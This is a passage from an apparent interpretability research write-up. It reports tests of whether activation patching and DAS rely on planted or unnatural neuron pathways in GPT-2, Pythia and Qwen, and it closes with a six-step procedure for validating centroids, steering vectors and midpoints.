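The exact scores are less stable than the overall pattern. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some scores by up to 0.21. On GPT-2's gender task, pooling successes across configurations instead of averaging each configuration's score lowered the range test's results from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77.

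#### Unnatural combinations

The range test often fails when each neuron has a normal value but the combination is unnatural. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1 and are always equal in natural runs. The state (1, 0) never occurs in those runs, but limiting each neuron to its range leaves that state unchanged. On in-range pathways, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

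Liu and Chen partly fixed this by projecting each later layer's activity onto a plane fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours with the same answer, then applying the range limits as before. In the example, the projection would move (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which fits the natural pattern. The two steps together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the gender task, scores reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. Only 6 of 24 Qwen configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to be scored on the gender task, but none of the tests was reliable on those 6.

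### Learned directions that find the planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models containing visible pathways to test whether it would use a hidden pathway rather than the natural mechanism. On the gender task, the planted units supplied over half of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the pathway.

On the agreement task, where the natural signal is stronger, GPT-2's share was at most 7%. The share was larger in the bigger models, reaching 47% to 76% in Qwen. So a high success rate for a learned direction is weak evidence about the model's own mechanism.

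Liu and Chen also tried learning the directions before planting any pathways, but this didn't fully prevent the problem. When they applied these directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength, the visible pathways still dominated 31% to 77% of the successes on the gender task. DAS couldn't have fitted the directions to pathways that didn't exist yet, so overshooting is the likely cause.

They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the clean model or the 32 directions in which activations vary most. If those directions contain the genuine signal, DAS should fail. On the gender task with visible pathways, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and planted pathways dominated 76% to 100% of those successes.

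#### Penalising unnatural activity downstream

Liu and Chen tried adding a term to the DAS objective that penalized later MLP activity for being far from natural activity for the intended answer. Unlike Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss, which applies to the patched state itself, this penalty applies to the state's downstream effects.

In GPT-2, on the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty lowered the share of successes dominated by planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could evidently find a direction that used the natural mechanism, but without the penalty its training objective did not favor one.

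The penalty didn't fix the restricted version of DAS. It reduced the success rate, in one case from 66% to 17%, but planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of the remaining successes. A penalty can favour the natural mechanism only if the search can use that mechanism. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### What the range test finds in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then looked for signs of hidden pathways in the original models. They called a success suspect if its score was above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, differences between averages, and ordinary DAS directions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

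To find out what this check could miss, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes from visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The low rates for standard interventions on these tasks are therefore good evidence that the interventions rarely rely on individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unnatural combinations of in-range activations.

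Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded 24% to 33% of the time when the learned direction and the single direction of greatest variation were excluded, but none of its 2,232 successes were suspect. The natural signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued in defence of DAS. Success after excluding the supposed mechanism therefore doesn't by itself show that there is an illusion.

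In Qwen, about 30% of restricted DAS successes on the agreement task were suspect (49 of 154 when excluding one direction of variation, and 47 of 155 when excluding four). On the gender task, 12% to 14% were suspect. All the suspect cases came from edits at the last token in layer 20, and they involved neurons that are active in normal runs but were outside their usual ranges. At the same location, full patches produced no suspect cases and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808.

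Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to turn off. Later layers may also react to the limits themselves, as they do to an ablation, which would exaggerate the loss. The suspect interventions also had larger margins than full patches. A decision with a margin ten times the natural one could lose 15% of it, score 1.5, and still be secure.

These interventions were also 2.5 to 7 times further from the local plane of natural activations than full patches at the same place. Distance would therefore have been a useful warning in the one setting where an unmodified model produced many suspect cases, although it was not useful in most of the benchmark.

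#### What planted pathways can show

The benchmark shows whether a test can detect a certain kind of pathway, but not how common such pathways are, because Liu and Chen chose their number, strength and thresholds. It is most informative when a test fails, because a distance measure that misses pathways this simple can't be relied on to rule out others. A test that finds them might still miss pathways that training produces.

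"Silent" also means silent only on the benchmark prompts, which come from a few templates. A planted unit that stays off for "The king from Paris said that" might switch on for a page of computer code. The same is true of real units, so a pathway that looks hidden on one task may be one the model normally uses on another.

The range test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, not pathways that run through attention or other positions. It also needs a clear choice of answers, so that there are natural runs with the same answer to compare against. For a steering vector that makes free-form text more cheerful, there is no obvious set of runs to use.

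### A procedure for centroids, steering vectors and midpoints

Someone with a centroid, a steering vector or a midpoint can combine these tests in the following order.

1. State the claim. "Adding this vector makes the answers more formal" is a claim about control, and the outputs are enough to test it. "The model represents formality along this direction" is a claim about the model's own mechanism, so it needs the later steps too. For a midpoint, decide whether the claim is that the output is intermediate or that the model has a state with an intermediate meaning.

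2. Choose the reference inputs. They should match the experiment's task, format, layer and token position, and include natural cases of whatever the altered state is supposed to represent. Keep some of them out of any average or fitted curve, so that the comparison doesn't reuse the same data. Then add inputs from other contexts, since a unit that is silent on one template may be active elsewhere.

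3. Compare the altered state with real activations and with matched random vectors. Measure its length, its Mahalanobis distance and its distance to the nearest real activation, and give the range of each for natural activations that you held back. Treat unusually low distances as a warning too. Then compare the effect on the output with the controls in the table below. As Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest, a completely random direction isn't enough by itself.

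| Artificial state | Real comparison | Matched random control |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | Individual activations from the same set | Centroid of an equally large random set of prompts |
| Steering vector | Activations from prompts that naturally produce the behaviour | Difference between averages after shuffling the labels, rescaled to the same length |
| Midpoint | Activations from prompts with the intermediate meaning, if there are any | Midpoints of unrelated pairs the same distance apart |

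4. Vary the strength and the context. Start well below the natural difference between the two conditions and increase from there, noting where the effect begins and where the text deteriorates. For a midpoint, test many points along the line to check for plateaus. Record the results for individual prompts as well as the average. Braun found that steering went the wrong way on more prompts when the two sets of activations overlapped along the steering direction, so it is worth plotting that overlap before steering at all. To look for dormant changes, include contexts in which the edit should have no effect.

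5. Test downstream. If the model chooses between fixed answers, limit the later neurons to their natural ranges and see how much of the decision remains, with and without the projection step. If the decision collapses, find out which neurons were responsible and whether they are active on other natural inputs. If it survives, you have evidence against visible pathways only. Comparing norm growth with that of natural activations is a further check that doesn't need fixed answers. Where possible, also patch in a real activation with the same intended meaning, and compare which later components respond.

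6. Report the divergence. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that isn't in the null space, along with tests of whether the result depends on context. Give each distance next to its natural baseline, the strength relative to the natural difference, and the share of successes that survived the range test. Include the settings where the edit failed or reversed the behaviour. If the altered state is unusual but passes the downstream tests, report both results and limit the claim to the inputs and components tested.
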